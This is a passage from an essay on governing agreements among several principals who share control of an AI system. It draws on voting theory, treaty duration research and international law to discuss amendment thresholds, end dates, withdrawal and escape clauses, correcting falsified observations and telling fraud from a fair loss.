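If votes are proportional to current weight and a simple majority is enough, Alice can rewrite the terms alone. She might leave the others 1 unit each and keep 96. A principal who foresaw this would value the agreement at only 15.5 units, less than the even split. The value is even that high only because each principal gives itself a 60% chance of being the one who rewrites the terms. Someone who thought the five technologies equally likely to win would value the agreement at 2.5 units.

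If changing the agreement requires two-thirds of the total weight, Alice needs one ally, who would bring their combined weight to 0.7. She could offer Bob 15 units, leave the other three 1 each and keep 82. If Bob refuses, she can make Carol the same offer. The four losers can block her only if they all hold out, and each has reason to fear that another will accept first. If Alice wins a second bet of the same kind, her weight rises to 0.9 and she no longer needs an ally.

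The combined rule in the last row resembles one in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which proposes that nine founding countries develop AGI together. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to settle most questions alone. Major decisions, including what the AI should aim at, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States could therefore veto such a decision but would need at least five other founders to pass one. Votes would depend on investment, so a country would not gain votes by forecasting well.

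For the five companies, a combined rule stops the losers from resetting the weights and makes it harder for Alice to exploit them. But if she finds two allies, the three of them could still exploit the other two principals. The parties can prevent this with a clause that no amendment may lower a principal's weight without that principal's consent. The odds formula would still change the weights, since everyone agreed to that at the start.

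### What each threshold costs

Requiring everyone's consent for everything would be slow and laborious. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) argue that a member of a group choosing a voting rule should consider both the harm from decisions made against their wishes and the time and effort needed to reach agreement. Requiring more people to agree makes the harm less likely but increases the time and effort. The best threshold minimizes the two combined.

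Bargaining costs are likely to rise steeply as the required vote approaches unanimity. When a proposal needs three votes out of five and one person demands too much, the others can seek someone else's vote. When it needs all five, nobody's vote can be replaced, so the most stubborn person gets the most and some worthwhile changes never happen.

The table applies this to five principals, with invented bargaining costs. It assumes that a decision harms every principal whose agreement was not required, and that each principal is equally likely to be one of them.

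| Consents required | Expected harm if 10 is at stake | Bargaining cost | Total | Total if 50 is at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 40 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 30.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 21 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| 5 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The best rule requires four consents when a principal can lose 10, and unanimity when it can lose 50. Buchanan and Tullock similarly conclude that people will accept less than full agreement for most public business, but want near-unanimity before others may alter property rights that the community has already settled. Their example is a zoning board that needs the consent of nearly all the neighbours before it changes the permitted use of a piece of land.

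A control agreement can follow the same division. The weights, the utility scales and the odds formula are the principals' settled rights, so changing them should require the consent of everyone who would lose by it. Decisions about maintenance, security and the choice of auditors can have a lower threshold for approval. But some technical decisions also affect the weights. Adding a sensor looks like maintenance, but it will gradually move weight to Alice if she forecasts its readings better than the others do.

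### Rules that survive a vote on themselves

Losers who cannot change the weights may try to change the amendment rule first. Until 2000, California required a two-thirds majority of voters to approve certain school bonds and taxes. But a simple majority could change that requirement through a ballot proposition, and that year 53.4% voted to lower it to 55%. *Choosing How to Choose* (Barbera and Jackson, 2004) uses this case to illustrate a rule that is bound to be unstable.

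A voting rule is self-stable if it would survive a vote held under the rule itself. If a change takes s votes, this means that no alternative rule is preferred by s or more voters. The definition comes from a model in which voters don't yet know which future changes they will favour, only how likely they are to favour one. Each voter wants to be on the winning side as often as possible.

If an odd number of voters are all equally likely to favour change, majority rule is the only self-stable rule. This is true even if each has only a 1% chance of favouring change. However the group eventually splits, each voter is more likely to be on the larger side, so they all prefer majority rule to a higher threshold.

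Voters who differ in how likely they are to favour change may have no self-stable rule. In one example, three voters have a 1/2 chance of favouring change, a fourth has 3/8 and a fifth has 3/16. The first three prefer a threshold of two votes, the fourth prefers three and the fifth prefers four. If the threshold is four, everyone but the fifth voter agrees to lower it to three. The first three voters can then lower it to two. Two votes are then enough for any change, so the fourth and fifth voters can raise it back to three. Nobody wants a threshold of one or five, so the group never settles.

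Barbera and Jackson prove that a group can always avoid this by using majority rule for ordinary business and requiring unanimity to change that rule. If the number of voters is odd, requiring all but one to agree is enough. Requiring four votes out of five would therefore protect majority rule among the five companies, because before their interests are clear, at least two of them will always decline to support a given change to it. The same requirement doesn't protect Alice's weight, because once Alice has won, the other four all want the same thing.

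The proof assumes equal votes, and Barbera and Jackson describe the weighted case as important and difficult. An agreement in which voting power changes with the AI's observations is even further from their model. But California's mistake is easy to avoid. The clause that protects the voting weights should be as hard to change as the weights themselves, and the number of digital keys the AI requires for a change should match the threshold written in the agreement.

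### Agreements with an end date

Governments often deal with uncertainty by agreeing for a limited time. In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, the political scientist Barbara Koremenos (2019) describes a random sample of 234 agreements made between 1925 and 2004, taken from the United Nations' treaty collection. Most had an end date. The share was just over half for environmental agreements and over 80% for economic ones, according to her book *The Continent of International Law* (2016).

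Koremenos found that states choose limited terms more often when events beyond their control could change who gains from a deal. Her *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005) adds that they do so more often if they dislike risk, and less often if a limited term is burdensome. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that existing agreements and institutions also affect the choice.

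The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 came close to setting weights in the sense used here, because each exporting country's quota also determined its voting power. Brazil and Colombia wanted to keep their large shares, while fast-growing African producers wanted room to expand. Koremenos argues that the dispute would have been intractable without an end date. The countries signed for a limited term and changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, by which time Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2% to 30.8%.

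End dates may also make it easier to reach agreement in the first place. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that negotiations took twice as long when the agreement had no end date, though part of this gap might arise because those agreements covered harder subjects. Koremenos's figures come from the texts of agreements and don't show how often states kept them.

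A limited term caps how much a party can lose by staying in a control agreement. Suppose Alice's victory leaves Bob 10 units a year worse off than an even split would. He could restore the even split by repudiating the agreement, but he would lose 25 units in sanctions. He stays if two years are left, because leaving would save him only 20 units, but he leaves if three years are left, because it would save him 30.

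The parties also need to decide at signing what happens when the term ends. If the current weights continue until everyone agrees to new ones, Alice has no reason to negotiate and the end date achieves nothing. If the agreement lapses, the parties bargain from whatever strength they have by then. A return to equal weights on a fixed date avoids both problems, and it needs no vote because it was part of the original agreement.

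Forethought suggests expiry dates as one way to make a deal between great powers modest enough to enforce. Its draft treaty for an international project is also temporary, with final terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. If AGI arrives before the members settle those terms, they may negotiate them already knowing which member it has made strongest. A weak member that wants protection against this needs at least the minimum shares in the final terms to be fixed beforehand.

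As with any other committee meeting, reviews within a term should leave the agreement's current terms in force until a change passes, and they should take place before important results, not only after them.

### Leaving, and escaping for a price

Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, reports that 70% of the international agreements in her sample have withdrawal clauses, which let a state leave, and 19% have escape clauses, which excuse a state from some obligations without ending its membership. Only 13 agreements, about 6%, have neither kind of clause and no end date. She argues that details such as notice periods and approval requirements stop states from using these clauses opportunistically.

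The Paris climate agreement barred notice of withdrawal during its first three years and then required a year's wait. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but the withdrawal only took effect in November 2020, the day after he lost an election, and the United States rejoined 107 days later. When Trump gave notice again in January 2025, the three-year bar had expired, and the country left about a year later. A notice period gives a government time to reconsider, or voters time to replace it, but it doesn't stop a government that still wants to leave.

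A withdrawal clause in a control agreement must also specify what a departing principal takes. Bob gets 10 units of computing time a year if his share is based on his current weight, and the result of the bet still holds. But if he can leave with his opening share, which is 20 units a year, every principal who lost weight in the bet will leave.

An escape clause can separate emergencies from regret by charging for its use. Suppose any principal may take an even share for one year by paying the others 25 units. After an ordinary loss, Bob would gain only 10 units from this, and even a principal whose weight had fallen to zero would gain only 20, so neither would pay. But if a cyberattack on Bob's company made the extra time worth 40 units to him, he would pay, and nobody would have to judge whether his emergency was genuine. Since 25 units is more than Bob receives in two years, the parties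 should take the payment from a deposit made at signing.

### Correcting the record

Errors of fact need a different procedure, because the party that gained from an error won't consent to correcting it, and the party that lost shouldn't have to make concessions to get it corrected. The parties can let an outside arbiter decide whether a recorded observation was true, then have the AI recalculate the weights.

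Suppose Alice's lead of 6 to 1 over each of the others came from two results, one that doubled her odds and one that tripled them. If the second was false and the arbiter can establish only that it never happened, her lead falls to 2 to 1, which gives her a weight of one third and each of the others one sixth. A complete reset would overcompensate the losers, because it would also cancel the result that Alice predicted fairly.

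Arbiters will sometimes be unable to tell what happened. They could then nullify the deal, an option that Forethought gives its AI arbiter, but doing so after a loss helps the loser. If nullification returned the weights to 0.2 each, Bob could double his share by creating enough doubt. The agreement should therefore let a recorded result stand unless the arbiter finds that it was wrong.

### Telling a wrong from a loss

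Some complaints justify reopening an agreement. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a state to challenge its consent on grounds of fraud or an essential error of fact, and in narrow circumstances to withdraw after a fundamental change that nobody foresaw. A useful check for a control agreement is whether the complaint would still make sense if the complainant had won. A complaint from Bob about falsified data would pass, because the data would still be falsified if his technology had come out on top, but a complaint only that his technology lost would not.

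Tampering with the evidence is clearly fraud, but it is less clear whether withholding information is. Suppose Alice had seen confidential test results before she signed. The others would probably not have accepted the bet if they had known. But every bet of this kind depends on people thinking they know better than their partners, and a rule against all private knowledge would let any loser reopen the terms. The principals can decide in advance what each must disclose. For example, they might have to share test results but not their own analysis of them.

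An unforeseen event is one that the agreement did not provide for. If all the principals gave a result some probability, they foresaw it, and those who thought it unlikely have simply lost. Catch-all categories cause trouble. Suppose Alice gave "some other technology" a 6% chance, the others gave it 1%, and a sixth technology that nobody had thought of wins. The odds formula again gives Alice a weight of 0.6, although she predicted no particular technology. The parties could agree that results in a catch-all category never change the weights, but they would then argue about what belongs in it.

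Courts have given states only narrow room to end a treaty because circumstances have changed. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's attempt to end a treaty with Czechoslovakia about dams on the Danube. Hungary pointed to the end of communism, the project's poorer economic prospects and new environmental knowledge. The court held that these changes did not radically transform Hungary's remaining obligations, and that the new environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseen.

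The hardest cases may involve a principal who claims not to have understood the terms. Suppose Bob knew the odds formula but not how often the AI would apply it. With estimates of 0.6 and 0.5, falling behind by 19 to 1 takes about twelve years on average at one observation a month, but less than two days at a hundred a day. Bob understood each clause but not their combined effect. He has a reasonable case if nobody showed him a forecast of how fast his weight could fall, but none if he signed one. Without a forecast, a government with its own experts has a weaker case than a small company.

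The timing of a complaint can also help distinguish a wrong from a loss. Suppose Bob notices a faulty sensor before the result is in. He could stay silent unless he loses, then complain and get the weights reset. This raises the value of the bet to him from 29 units to about 39 and leaves the others worse off. Under the Vienna Convention, a state that learns of an error or fraud and then carries on as if the treaty were valid can lose the right to object. A control agreement could likewise require principals to report, before the result is in, any fault they know of.
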